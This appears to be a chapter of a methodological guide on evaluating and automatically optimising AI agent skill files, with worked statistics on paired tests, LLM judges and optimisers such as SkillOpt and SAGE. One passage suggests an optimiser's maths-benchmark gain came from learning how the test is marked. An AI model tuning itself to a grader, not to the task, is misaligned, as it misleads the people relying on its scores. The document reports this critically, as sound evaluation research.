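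Most of these counts come from a model that detects smells imperfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.78 on human-labelled files. More importantly, the study didn't measure whether skills with fewer smells work better, which Hong and colleagues say is an open question. The advice came from guides and blog posts, so a majority in its favour shows only that it is popular. And a fault that nearly every skill has can't explain why some skills work and others don't.

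The experiments also give reason to doubt some of the practices. Hong and colleagues count a fixed series of commands as a smell, but Shaposhnikov and colleagues found the largest gains where skills spell out exact steps. Hong and colleagues also count it as a smell when details haven't been moved to another file, but SkillJuror found no clear benefit from moving them. Twenty of the 26 smells are things that a file lacks. Adding them all would make a skill much longer, and models follow a smaller share of the rules when the list is long.

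Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning about their own checks, which found at least one defect in 91.8% of public skills. One of the most common defects was a heading that repeats the skill's name, which wastes a few tokens but is unlikely to spoil a task. A published password is much more serious, but it also counts as one defect. Lists like these can remind an author what to check, but even a skill with few defects still needs to be run to see whether it works.

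### Does revising a skill help?

There is more direct evidence that revision can work. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, assess seven properties of a skill: valid format, clear triggers, a body that matches the description, technical detail, a complete workflow, explicit inputs and outputs, and guidance on failures. Simple rules check the format. For each of the other six, the researchers fed an open model pairs of skills that differed mainly in that property. The model represents each text internally as a long list of numbers. Averaging the differences between the good and bad versions gives a direction, b, and a new skill's score is:

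s = h · b

Here h is the model's representation of the new skill, and the score measures how far h lies in the direction of the good examples.

In the main test, a model revised skills with or without these scores. Agents then attempted SkillsBench tasks that give partial credit. The average result was 18.6 out of 100 with the original skills, 38.3 after an ordinary revision and 48.1 after a revision guided by the scores. SkillEval calls these figures pass rates, although they are average scores.

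About two thirds of the improvement came from simply asking a model to revise the skill. The diagnosis added another 9.8 points, a useful gain if it holds up on other tasks. The original skills performed so badly that a revision could hardly make them worse, so revising a skill that already works probably won't bring similar gains. The comparison also didn't include a condition without a skill, so we can't tell whether the revised skills worked better than using none.

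We also don't know which of the properties matter. Five property scores each correlated almost equally with a skill's benefit, between 0.779 and 0.787, and combining all the scores gave a lower correlation of 0.716. The scores may all measure much the same thing. They also can't predict how well a skill fits a particular task. One spreadsheet skill, with its text unchanged, helped 66.7 points more on one task than on another.

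### A weak skill, rewritten

Suppose somebody in the accounts office has written this skill for expense claims:

```
---
name: receipts
description: Helps with receipts.
---

You are an expert bookkeeper. Read the receipts carefully
with the best tool available. Follow the expenses policy.
Produce an accurate spreadsheet and double-check your work.
```

It doesn't say when to use it, where the policy is or what an accurate spreadsheet would contain. A better version might be:

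```
---
name: claim-expenses
description: Turns photographed receipts into an expense
  claim. Use when someone wants to be repaid for money
  they have spent on work.
---

1. Run: python scripts/read_receipts.py receipts/
   It saves the text of each receipt in text/.
2. Save the date, currency and total of every receipt in
   fields.csv. Use any method, but keep one row per receipt.
3. Mark every meal above 40 euros "needs approval". If there
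   is a hotel bill, read references/hotels.md first.
4. If a total is unreadable, run step 1 again with --enhance.
   If that fails, enter "unreadable". Do not guess.
5. Build claim.xlsx from fields.csv. Open it and check that
   every receipt has a row and that all readable totals match
   fields.csv. After any correction, rebuild and check again.
```

The evidence behind these changes varies in strength:

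| Change | Finding behind it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The description states the job and when to use the skill | Bland labels made skills compete in Kang's test | Large effect, but only 32 tasks |
| The expert role is gone | Expert roles made models break more of their other rules | Same direction in all five models listed earlier |
| Step 1 gives an exact command | Concrete procedures did best in Shaposhnikov and colleagues' study | Many tasks, but the score rewards following the skill |
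| Steps 1 and 2 save intermediate files | The receipt task in Cheng and colleagues' study | Zero to three successes out of three, on one task |
| Step 2 fixes the result but not the method | An agent ran out of time with a prescribed method | A single case |
| The meal limit is in the main file and the hotel rules are separate | Splitting files helped some tasks and hurt others in SkillJuror | No clear effect on average |
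| Step 4 limits retries, and step 5 checks the finished file | Practices that Cheng and colleagues drew from run logs | Plausible, but not tested separately |

The meal limit and the hotel rules may well matter most in the new version, because they are the office's own policy.

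## How can one tell that a new version is better?

The accounts office now has two versions of its expenses skill, the vague original and the rewrite with exact steps. The rewrite reads better, but the office still has to run both versions, because how well a skill reads is a poor guide to how well it works. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) measured how much 62 skills helped agents at work. A program and a model judge had each scored the skill files, and neither score predicted the benefit (the rank correlations were −0.02 and −0.03), although the study could have missed a modest relationship with so few skills.

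### Writing the test

The office first writes down what a correct claim looks like: one row per receipt, the right total and currency, meals above 40 euros marked, and no guessed figures. Someone who has never seen the skill should be able to use this list to pass or fail a spreadsheet.

Next it collects cases. Most should be real claims from the past year, but the office also needs rare situations and requests that the skill should leave alone:

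| Kind | Case | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Four clear receipts in euros | Four rows with the right totals |
| Ordinary | A train ticket and a meal for 52 euros | The meal is marked "needs approval" |
| Edge | A receipt with a faded total | "unreadable", not a guess |
| Edge | The same receipt photographed twice | ? |
| Should not apply | "What did we spend on travel last year?" | The agent doesn't open the skill |

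Neither version of the skill covers duplicate receipts. The office has to decide how to handle them before it can grade that case, and the skill should probably include that decision. Edge cases need a separate pass rate, because a test full of them would make the skill look worse than it is in everyday use.

Test requests should sound like a colleague's and contain no hints from the skill. Shaposhnikov and colleagues have an agent discard test tasks that reveal the solution or the grading criteria. Such leaks are easy to miss. Their own example task includes an instruction to log in through a setting called HF_TOKEN, and a hidden criterion awards points for relying only on that setting. An agent could probably earn those points without the skill.

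The choice of baseline depends on what the office wants to know:

| Baseline | What the office learns if the rewrite wins |
|---|---|
| No skill | The skill is worth having |
| The current version | The rewrite is an improvement |
| "Make an expense claim from these receipts. Mark meals above 40 euros." | The rest of the text is useful |
| A public expenses skill | Maintaining its own skill is worth the trouble |

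It is easy to forget to compare a new version with a short, plain one. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, included this kind of control when they tested prompts written by optimisation software. They made eleven one-line edits to the original prompt, changing only how strict the model should be in doubtful cases. On a set of toxic and harmless online comments, only five of the 25 software-written prompts outperformed these edits.

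Before running any tests, the office should also decide what counts as a pass, how many runs it will make and which comparison will determine whether the new version is better. Marchenko and Somov did this for five follow-up studies, with 18 written predictions. Five held, nine failed and four partly held. In one case, recalculating the threshold after seeing the results would have made a failed prediction count as a success.

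The office then tests every version on the same cases with the same model, harness and files. Each run starts in a new session, because text left over from one case can affect the next. Alternating between versions also helps, because if the office ran one version on Monday and the other on Friday, a model update on Wednesday could look like an effect of the rewrite.

### Reading the failures

A pass rate alone doesn't show what changed between versions. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested rewritten prompts for a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents that judges whether evidence supports a claim. On 120 examples, the best rewrite corrected seven errors and caused none. All seven errors were abstentions, which the grading counted as wrong, and the panel gave the right verdict in each case with the new prompt. The rewrite therefore raised the score by making the panel abstain less often,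 which is an improvement only for someone who wants fewer abstentions.

Ji also found 49 examples that the panel got wrong with the original prompt and all seven alternatives. Rewording is unlikely to fix errors like these, so an author should look for another cause, such as missing information or a limit of the model.

Some failures don't show up in the final answer. Kevin and colleagues ran a public skill for cleaning up transcripts on a file that contained a fake secret key. The key wasn't in the final file, and the agent got full marks for accuracy both with and without the skill. But with the skill, the agent left the key in an intermediate file. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to inspect everything an agent saves.

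### Counting wins and regressions

Suppose the office runs each version once on 50 claims. The original passes 30 (60%) and the rewrite passes 35 (70%). If these were results from two separate sets of claims, the difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 19 percentage points:

margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.19

For simplicity, the formula assumes a pass rate of 60% for both versions. With a margin this wide, a 10-point gain is weak evidence that the new version is better.

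But both versions attempted the same 50 claims, and the margin above ignores this. Some claims are hard for any version, and comparing the results claim by claim removes that source of variation:

| | Rewrite passes | Rewrite fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original passes | 27 | 3 |
| Original fails | 8 | 12 |

The rewrite has eight wins (claims that only it passed) and three regressions (claims that only the original passed). The other 39 claims are ties.

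If the two versions were equally good, each of the 11 remaining claims would be as likely to be a win as a regression, like a coin toss. Eleven tosses have 2¹¹ = 2,048 equally likely sequences. Of these, 165 contain exactly eight wins, 55 contain nine, 11 contain ten and one contains eleven. Chance alone would therefore give eight or more wins in 232 of 2,048 cases, or 11% of the time. In general, with w wins and m wins and regressions together:

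p = [C(m, w) + C(m, w+1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2ᵐ

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of m. The test is called the one-sided exact McNemar test, and *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies it to edits of skills. It counts only results in favour of the new version, which suits an office that will keep the original unless the rewrite is better. If either of two new versions could win, the p-value doubles.

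The balance of wins and regressions matters more than the gain in the pass rate:

| Wins | Regressions | Gain on 50 tasks | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 4 points | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0 | 16 points | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 points | 0.03 |
| 8 | 3 | 10 points | 0.11 |
| 20 | 15 | 10 points | 0.25 |

The last three rows have the same gain, but five wins with no regressions are much harder to explain by chance than 20 wins with 15 regressions.

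An office may also care more about breaking a claim than about fixing one. Wang, Xia and colleagues allow for this with a weight, λ. The test then replaces the fair coin with one that gives a win with probability λ / (1 + λ). If a regression is twice as bad as a win is good, that probability is two thirds. The p-value for eight wins and three regressions rises from 0.11 to 0.47, while eight wins with no regressions still gives 0.04. Whatever the weight, the office still needs to read the three regressions, because it may not want the rewrite at all if one of them contains an invented total.

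### How many tasks are enough?

Pairing reduces the number of tasks a test needs. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that paired tests needed fewer questions than unpaired tests for all 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, by a median factor of 2.15. Two versions of the same skill probably share more failures than two models do, in which case pairing would help more.

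The tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, are roughly:

N = 7.84 × (d − g²) / g²

Here g is the gain and d is the share of tasks on which the versions differ. The office's versions differ on 22% of claims. If that share is typical, the office needs about 165 claims to detect a 10-point gain and about 680 to detect a 5-point gain. With 50 claims, it will often miss a real 10-point gain.

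Larger test sets make it possible to detect much smaller differences between prompts. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared three document-classification prompts on the same documents, and therefore used the exact paired test. The uncertainty in a difference was about 0.35 percentage points either way with 38,377 documents, and between 1.2 and 2.4 points with 1,001.

The usual threshold of 0.05 has no special meaning. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, based on 10,042 questions, an approximate version of the paired test gave p = 0.049 and the exact version gave p = 0.054. The evidence was the same, so the difference is no reason to change a decision.

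### Repeats are not new tasks

Running each claim five times gives the office 250 results per version, but they still come from 50 claims. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured what extra runs add, using 16 models and 99 programming problems with five runs each. A score varies because of the choice of problems and because of chance in each run:

variance of the score = (B + W / R) / N

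B is the variance between problems, W is the average variance between runs of the same problem, R is the number of runs per problem, and N is the number of problems. More runs per problem reduce only the second term, which contains W. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so most repeats added little information.

Treating every run as a separate problem made the margin of error for new problems about half as wide as it should have been. Even repeating each problem without limit would narrow a correct margin by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

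Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, seems to disagree, because averaging over repeated answers helped a great deal there. On a test of 164 programming problems, this is roughly how large a difference between two typical models has to be before it is statistically significant:

| Comparison | One answer per problem | Averaged over many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
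| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

The two papers measure different things. Zhou and colleagues estimate the precision of one model's score, which depends mainly on how hard the problems are. In a paired comparison, much of the variation from difficulty cancels out, and Wang finds that random variation in the answers usually makes up most of the rest. Repeats are therefore a good way to find out which of two versions does better on the claims at hand, though a poor way to estimate how often a skill will succeed on future claims. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature, which makes answers vary less.

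To use the repeats correctly, the office first calculates each version's pass rate on each claim. If the rewrite passes three of three runs and the original passes one, that claim counts as one win for the rewrite, not two. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem in a pilot, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems if more runs would add little. New cases also cover situations that repeats can't, since running 50 claims in euros a hundred times would not show how either version handles a receipt in yen.

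### The luck of the best of many

An author who writes several versions and keeps the one with the highest score tends to overestimate how good it is. Suppose 20 new versions are all exactly as good as the current one. If the author tests each separately at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly better is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The version with the highest score may not be the best one. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tried eight prompts for sorting 120 support tickets on a small model. The prompt that scored highest on a random 20 of these tickets was an inferior one 43% of the time. A sound statistical test of all eight prompts would rarely have told any of them apart with 20 tickets, but with 80 it ruled out the worst prompt 97% of the time.

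Marchenko and Somov calculated how much of a winning prompt's gain to expect from luck. They tested 36 alternative prompts on 3,584 of the online comments. They divided the comments into eight groups, such as those that mention a particular religion, and scored each prompt by the model's accuracy on the group where it did worst. The best prompt scored 1.9 percentage points higher than the original.

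They then simulated the same contest with no real differences between the prompts. A program drew 4,000 random samples from the test comments and calculated every prompt's gain in each one. It subtracted the prompt's actual gain, which left only random variation, and recorded the best of the 36 results for each sample. By luck alone, the winning prompt gained 2.7 points on average and at least 1.9 points in 74% of the samples, so the original result is no evidence that the winning prompt is better.

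Some winning prompts improve scores by more than chance would explain. On another dataset, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, compared with the 1.4 expected from chance alone (p = 0.014).

The simplest protection is to choose a version on one set of tasks (the development set) and measure it on tasks that played no part in the choice (the held-out test set). Ji's results show why this matters:

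| Prompt | 24 development examples | 120 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 53.3% |
| Rewrite that started with the sceptic's role | 66.7% | 59.2% |
| Rewrite that started with the domain expert's role | 66.7% | 50.8% |

The two rewrites tied on the development set, but one turned out better than the original and the other worse.

A held-out set doesn't help if the author picks the best of several results on it. Ji's winning rewrite had seven wins and no regressions, for a two-sided p-value of 0.016, but it was one of seven alternatives. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of attempts, which gives 0.11. Ji then repeated the comparison with 120 examples and found a gain of 5.0 points (p = 0.03). The repeat is arguably better evidence, because Ji had already picked the winner.

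The same problem arises if the office reads the held-out failures, revises the skill and tests it on the same claims again. Those claims have become development tasks, so the office needs new ones for the final measurement.

### Choosing and checking a grader

A script is the best grader for anything it can check, such as whether every receipt has a row. It gives the same verdict every time, but it can only catch mistakes that someone anticipated. *RubricCraft* (2026) cites EvalPlus, which added 80 times more tests to a programming benchmark. The new tests exposed wrong programs that had passed the old ones and changed the ranking of the models.

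People can notice mistakes that nobody anticipated, but they may favour the version they wrote. The office should therefore remove the version labels and mix the outputs before anyone grades them. Having two people grade some of the same outputs is also worthwhile. If they often disagree, the criteria are too vague.

A model judge is cheaper than a person, but its verdicts can shift with the wording of its prompt, and it may not apply the stated criterion at all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with 1,000 medical conversations by reversing the criterion and leaving the answer unchanged. This should reverse the verdict, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so a few may have been faulty, but hardly enough to explain such low figures. An author can run the same check on a dozen outputs in a few minutes.

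Using several judges helps less if they are copies of one model. In Ji's panel, the errors of two agents with different roles had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the dataset.

The usual way to validate a judge is to measure its agreement with people. Arawjo used real essays by 860 students on four topics to show that high agreement is not enough. Six models graded the essays, and their average scores had a kappa of 0.66 with human grades on a random sample, which many researchers would call substantial agreement. The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but scores from two trained people who had graded every essay did not (p = 0.47). The models had been slightly too generous to essays on one topic and slightly too harsh on another.

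The same can happen with two versions of a skill. If the rewrite produces longer explanations and the judge gives longer explanations higher scores, the rewrite gains points it doesn't deserve. Measuring agreement over all outputs together can hide this bias, so the office needs to compare the judge's errors on each version.

Arawjo corrects for such errors with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

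corrected gain = judge's gain on all tasks + (human gain − judge's gain on the tasks people also graded)

Suppose a judge grades 200 claims under both versions and finds a gain of 10 points. People grade 40 of those claims and find a gain of 5 points, where the judge found 12. The judge overstated the gain on those 40 by 7 points, so the corrected estimate for all 200 is 10 − 7 = 3 points. The full method also widens the margin of error because people graded only 40 claims.

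For this to work, the office must pick the claims for human grading at random, and the graders shouldn't know which version produced which output. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-graded tasks per version, with a minimum of 15. The office must also use different claims to refine the judge's prompt. If it adjusts the prompt until the judge agrees with these grades, the measured agreement will overstate how well the judge matches human graders on new claims.

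Whether a judge is worth the effort depends on the number of tasks. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human grades the combination is worth:

effective grades = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / N))

Here n is the number of human grades, N is the number of tasks and ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and people's grades. With 30 human grades, 300 tasks and a ρ² of 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, the result is equivalent to 47 human grades. With only 50 tasks it is 36, so the judge adds the equivalent of six human grades. An office with 50 claims would do better to grade the other 20 by hand.

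### Criteria that change during grading

It is hard to settle the criteria in advance. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool that helps people set up graders, and noticed what they call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading leads them to change the criteria. Some criteria depend on the outputs a person has seen. For example, the accounts office would not think to ban a row for the tip until an agent had added one.

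*RubricCraft* builds on this work and treats a criterion as defective if it can't distinguish between solutions. That makes sense when choosing between versions, since a criterion that every output meets doesn't help with the choice. But the office should keep such a criterion if failing it would be serious, because the next version may be the first to fail it.

Criteria drift and fixed grading are compatible if they happen at different stages. The office can revise its list of criteria as often as it likes while grading development outputs, then freeze the list and use it to grade both versions on the held-out claims. If a serious new fault turns up during this final grading, the office should report it but not quietly add a criterion that one version happens to fail.

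### Two working examples

Anthropic's skill-creator, which SkillsBench used to have models write skills, also includes tools for testing them. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes how a skill's author supplies test requests, any files they need and a description of a good result. Separate agents then run the tests in parallel, each in a clean context, and a benchmark mode records the pass rate, time and tokens. Anthropic's *Skill Creator* lists four agents: one runs the skill, one grades the output, one compares two versions without knowing which is which, and one suggests improvements.

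Public Agent Wiki's *skill-creator skill (anthropics/skills)*, a copy of the skill's file, has the agent start the runs that use the skill at the same time as the baseline runs, and draft the checks while both are in progress. This order is sensible too, because the checks are written before anyone has read the finished results.

Anthropic reports that its PDF skill had trouble with forms that have no fillable fields. It isolated the problem through tests and fixed it by positioning new text using the coordinates of text already on the page. Anthropic also used the tool to revise the descriptions of six public skills, and five then loaded more reliably. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the improvement or the number of requests, so this is only mild evidence.

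Kevin and colleagues' method, ACES, is for companies with many skills. It runs each test case with and without the skill, keeping the task, model and other installed skills the same. Some of the other skills are decoys, so the agent has to pick the right one. A suggested starter set has four kinds of request: one that names the skill, one that describes the job without naming it, one with extra background, and one that the skill should not handle.

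ACES then scores each run on six measures and averages the differences, which gives the *Skill Lift*. Over 947 cases from 58 skills at NVIDIA and elsewhere, the average score rose from 0.53 to 0.75, a lift of 0.21. The lift was positive in 689 cases, zero in 171 and negative in 87. Kevin and colleagues also calculated the margin of error by resampling whole skills instead of single cases. This widened the margin somewhat, as expected when many cases share a skill, but the lift remained clearly positive.

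The headline figure probably overstates the benefit. One of the six measures is whether the agent opened the right SKILL.md, which it can't do when the skill has been withheld. Even the accuracy measure depends partly on whether the agent identified the correct skill. The share of the user's goal achieved is a fairer measure, and it rose from 0.47 to 0.69. That is still a large gain, but the scores came from model judges that nobody had checked against human judgments.

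NVIDIA has released the method as an open-source tool called SkillEvaluator and uses it to test its public skill catalogue continuously.

### Is all this worth it for a small skill?

A full test can easily cost more than a small skill will ever save. Running two versions three times each on 50 claims takes 300 runs. At about 60 cents per run, as in the SkillJuror experiment with agents, that is $180. If a person needs two minutes to grade each result, grading takes another ten hours, and for most offices people's time is the main expense. Short questions are far cheaper to run than agents. All the model queries in Marchenko and Somov's study, which used dozens of prompts and thousands of examples, cost $89.82.

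The effort spent on testing should depend on how often people will use the skill and how much damage a mistake could do. Kevin and colleagues run quick automatic checks on every change to a skill and save live tests for new releases, high-risk skills and changes that a reviewer is unsure about.

For a skill that a few colleagues use each week, a reasonable minimum might be:

1. Collect ten cases: seven ordinary ones, two edge cases and one request the skill should not handle.
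2. Write down what a correct result looks like for each.
3. Run the new version, the current version and no skill once each, always in a new session.
4. Hide the labels, mix the outputs, and mark each one as a pass or a fail.
5. Read every regression before deciding.
6. Keep the cases, and add a new one whenever the skill fails in real use.

This test takes 30 runs and about an hour of grading. It will catch common faults but not rare ones. The chance of seeing a fault at least once in ten claims is 97% if it affects 30% of claims, but only 40% if it affects 5%. The test can also detect a large improvement, since five wins and no regressions give a one-sided p-value of 0.03.

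Most small tests will be inconclusive, but the office still has to choose a version. If both versions cost about the same and the office can easily switch back, eight wins against three regressions is enough to justify adopting the rewrite, provided none of the regressions is serious. That evidence is too weak to justify advising other offices to rewrite their skills in the same way. If the results are closer, the shorter version is the sensible choice because it costs less to run and is easier to maintain.

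## Can software improve a skill by trial and error?

The accounts office could keep revising its expenses skill by hand: run it on some claims, read the failures, change a few lines and test again. A program can run the same loop without a person:

1. An agent attempts a batch of tasks with the current skill.
2. A second model, the editor, reads the logs and proposes changes.
3. The agent attempts a different set of tasks with the changed skill.
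4. The program keeps the new version if it scores better, and otherwise returns to the old one.

Then the loop starts again. It changes only the text, not the agent's model. Researchers call such a program a *skill optimiser*, or a prompt optimiser if it edits a prompt. Reported gains range from nothing to more than 50 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues, who applied the exact paired test to skills, trace the idea of improving skills by trial and error to prompt optimisers. OPRO has a model propose new wordings of an instruction, guided by the scores of earlier ones. DSPy treats a system of several model calls as one program and searches for prompts and examples that improve the final result. TextGrad uses written criticism instead of a score and passes it back to each prompt that contributed to the output.

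GEPA, from 2025, gives the editor the full log of a run, including tool calls and their results, with comments on what went wrong. It also keeps several versions. Suppose version A passes three of four claims and version B passes two, including the one that A fails. GEPA may edit either version, whereas an optimiser that kept only the version with the best average would discard B and lose whatever helped it pass that claim.

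### How SkillOpt revises a skill

*SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) adds several controls to this loop. Its optimiser, SkillOpt, divides the tasks into three sets. The editor reads runs from the training set, results on the selection set determine which changes stay, and the test set is used only to measure the finished skill.

In each step, the agent attempts 40 training tasks. The editor separates failures from successes and reads them in groups of eight. It uses the failures to decide which rules to add or correct, and the successes to see what already works. Reading in groups helps because a rule based on a single failure tends to cover only that case. For example, after reading one bad expense claim, the editor might add "the Lisbon hotel bill is in euros". After reading eight, it might find that five lack a currency and add "put a currency code in every row".

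The editor merges the proposed edits, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. The program then applies only the highest-ranked edits, at most four per step at first and later two. Yang and colleagues compare this cap to the learning rate in ordinary training, which limits how far a model's parameters move at once. Without a cap, the editor could rewrite the whole skill and lose rules that work.

The agent then attempts the selection tasks, and the program accepts the new version only if its score is strictly higher. The editor gets a list of recently rejected edits and how much each lowered the score, so it can try something else.

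SkillOpt makes four passes through the training tasks. After each pass, it runs 20 tasks twice, once with the previous pass's skill and once with the current one. The editor uses the comparison to write longer-term advice in a part of the skill that ordinary edits can't overwrite. This advice also has to raise the selection score.

### What SkillOpt gained

These are GPT-5.5's test scores on spreadsheet tasks, questions about office documents, and advanced multiple-choice mathematics:

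| Skill | SpreadsheetBench | OfficeQA | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 33.1 | 37.6 |
| Written by a model in one go | 43.2 | 51.7 | 40.0 |
| Written by a person | 72.9 | 66.9 | 38.4 |
| Optimised by GEPA | 73.6 | 63.9 | 43.2 |
| Optimised by SkillOpt | 80.7 | 72.1 | 66.9 |

SkillOpt did best or tied for best in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness that Yang and colleagues tested. But on SpreadsheetBench, the human-written skill achieved four fifths of SkillOpt's gain.

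A short text can hardly teach GPT-5.5 advanced mathematics, so the gain on LiveMath may have come from learning how the test is marked. Under one of the learned rules, when a question asks for the strongest true statement, the model should prefer a stronger result that it can justify over a weaker one that is also true. The optimiser probably derived this rule from how the test distinguishes the right answer from other true statements, and a person who knew how the test was marked could have written the rule in one sentence.

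SkillOpt's headline scores are probably a little high. Its 80.7 on SpreadsheetBench matches the best result in a comparison of three schedules for the edit cap, and its 66.9 on LiveMath matches the best in a comparison of five cap sizes. This suggests that Yang and colleagues chose the settings by their test scores, in which case the headline scores include some luck. With the default settings, SkillOpt scored 77.5 on SpreadsheetBench and 61.3 on LiveMath, still higher than every alternative in the table.

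It is less clear which controls matter. With the default cap of four edits, the LiveMath score was 61.3 in most comparisons but 56.5 in another, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Removing the cap lowered the score by 1.8 points on SpreadsheetBench and 4.0 on LiveMath, and removing the memory of rejected edits lowered it by 4.6 and 2.4. Removing both the end-of-pass advice and the editor's notes on which kinds of edit had worked caused the largest drop, 22.5 points on SpreadsheetBench, but lowered the LiveMath score by only 1.6.

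The final skills were short, between 379 and 1,995 tokens, and came from only one to four accepted "edits", each of which is an update that can contain several changes. The spreadsheet skill grew from 224 to 1,995 tokens in four updates. Producing it took 21.4 million tokens, while a skill for general-knowledge questions took 213.8 million. This work is done only once, but it is easier to justify for a skill that a company uses every day.

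### When a higher average hides broken tasks

SkillOpt accepts or rejects a new version of a skill based only on its average score. If a new version of the expenses skill fixes twelve claims and breaks eleven, it gets one more claim right overall, so the program keeps it. Later edits then build on a skill that gets eleven claims wrong that it used to get right.

Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They define the regression rate as the share of tasks the skill solved before an accepted edit but fails after it. With the model DeepSeek-V4, SkillOpt's rule had a regression rate of 36.5% on LiveMath and 42.8% on OfficeQA.

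Their replacement, SAGE (September 2026), accepts an edit only if it meets three conditions:

- w − λℓ > 0
- p < α
- ℓ / n ≤ τ

Here w and ℓ are the numbers of wins and regressions, n is the number of tasks that the current skill solves, and λ is the weight on regressions from the previous section. The second condition is the paired test with that weight, and α is its significance threshold. The third condition sets a limit, τ, on the share of solved tasks that an edit may break. If an edit fails any condition, the current skill stays.

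Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Skill*, use a looser test. Their program requires more wins than regressions, and also:

(w − ℓ − 1) / √(w + ℓ) ≥ 1

The rules can lead to different decisions about the same edit. This table uses a threshold of 5% for SAGE and assumes that the edit stays within the limit on broken tasks:

| Wins | Regressions | SkillOpt | Prompt2Skill | SAGE, λ = 1 | SAGE, λ = 2 |
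|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| 8 | 3 | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| 5 | 0 | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| 8 | 0 | accept | accept | accept | accept |

The accounts office's rewrite, with eight wins and three regressions, would pass the first two rules and fail SAGE. A strict rule also rejects real improvements. An edit that fixes two claims and breaks none cannot pass SAGE at the 5% threshold, because two wins are too few to rule out chance.

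To compare the rules, Wang and colleagues let SkillOpt propose the edits in both conditions and changed only how the program accepted them. They gave both the same budget and used five benchmarks and four models. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4:

| Benchmark | Regression rate, SkillOpt | Regression rate, SAGE | Final score, SkillOpt | Final score, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 36.5% | 0% | 34.15 | 48.78 |
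| OfficeQA | 42.8% | 0% | 32.93 | 45.12 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 16.6% | 0% | 47.56 | 51.22 |
| SearchQA | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.71 | 84.15 |
| ALFWorld | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.58 | 72.92 |

SAGE had a lower regression rate in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the same rate in the other one. Its final score was higher in all 20, by 8.73 points on average. Comparing versions task by task, without the significance test, gave 6.20 of those points.

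The low regression rates alone are weak evidence, since a program that rejected every edit would cause no regressions. The final scores are better evidence, but the comparison doesn't include the starting skill, so some of SAGE's advantage may come from leaving a decent skill alone while SkillOpt's rule made it worse. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many tasks each score is based on, which makes the smaller differences hard to judge.

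SAGE also leaves some room for luck, because it controls the risk of error for each edit separately, but a loop tests many edits on the same selection tasks. Prompt2Skill reduces this problem by drawing a fresh batch of tasks in each round. It uses a separate fixed set only once, at the end, to choose among the accepted versions.

### How much of the gain survives on unseen tasks

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, compared scores on the data that guided the optimiser with scores on new data. Over 17 edited prompts, the average gain was 7.9 percentage points on the first and 5.2 on the second, so about two thirds of it survived. The average hides large differences between tasks, as these four cases show:

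| Task | Model | Gain on development data | Gain on test data | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing private details | GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |
| Following output rules | GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| Spotting legal hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Spotting legal hearsay | GPT-4o mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |

The two-thirds figure is only a rough guide because the models are old, each test had at most 66 items, and some answers would have changed without any edit. But the hearsay results show that development data can be misleading, since a gain of 12 points there became a small loss on the test.

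Mitra and Mahmud also tried giving the editor a list of the items that its last edit had fixed or broken. In a small experiment on the hearsay task, an average of 3.1 answers changed in each round with the list, compared with 5.2 without it, but test accuracy still fell by more than five points in both cases.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA to rewrite the prompts of an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. A score from 0 to 1 combined the correctness of the answer with the quality of its citations. GEPA chose between versions by their scores on 24 tasks, where the score rose from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 tasks about other topics, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781. This gain of 0.079 is well beyond what chance would explain, but it is less than half the gain of 0.202 on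 the 24 tasks. Of the 500 tasks, the new prompts did better on 287, worse on 147 and equally well on 66.

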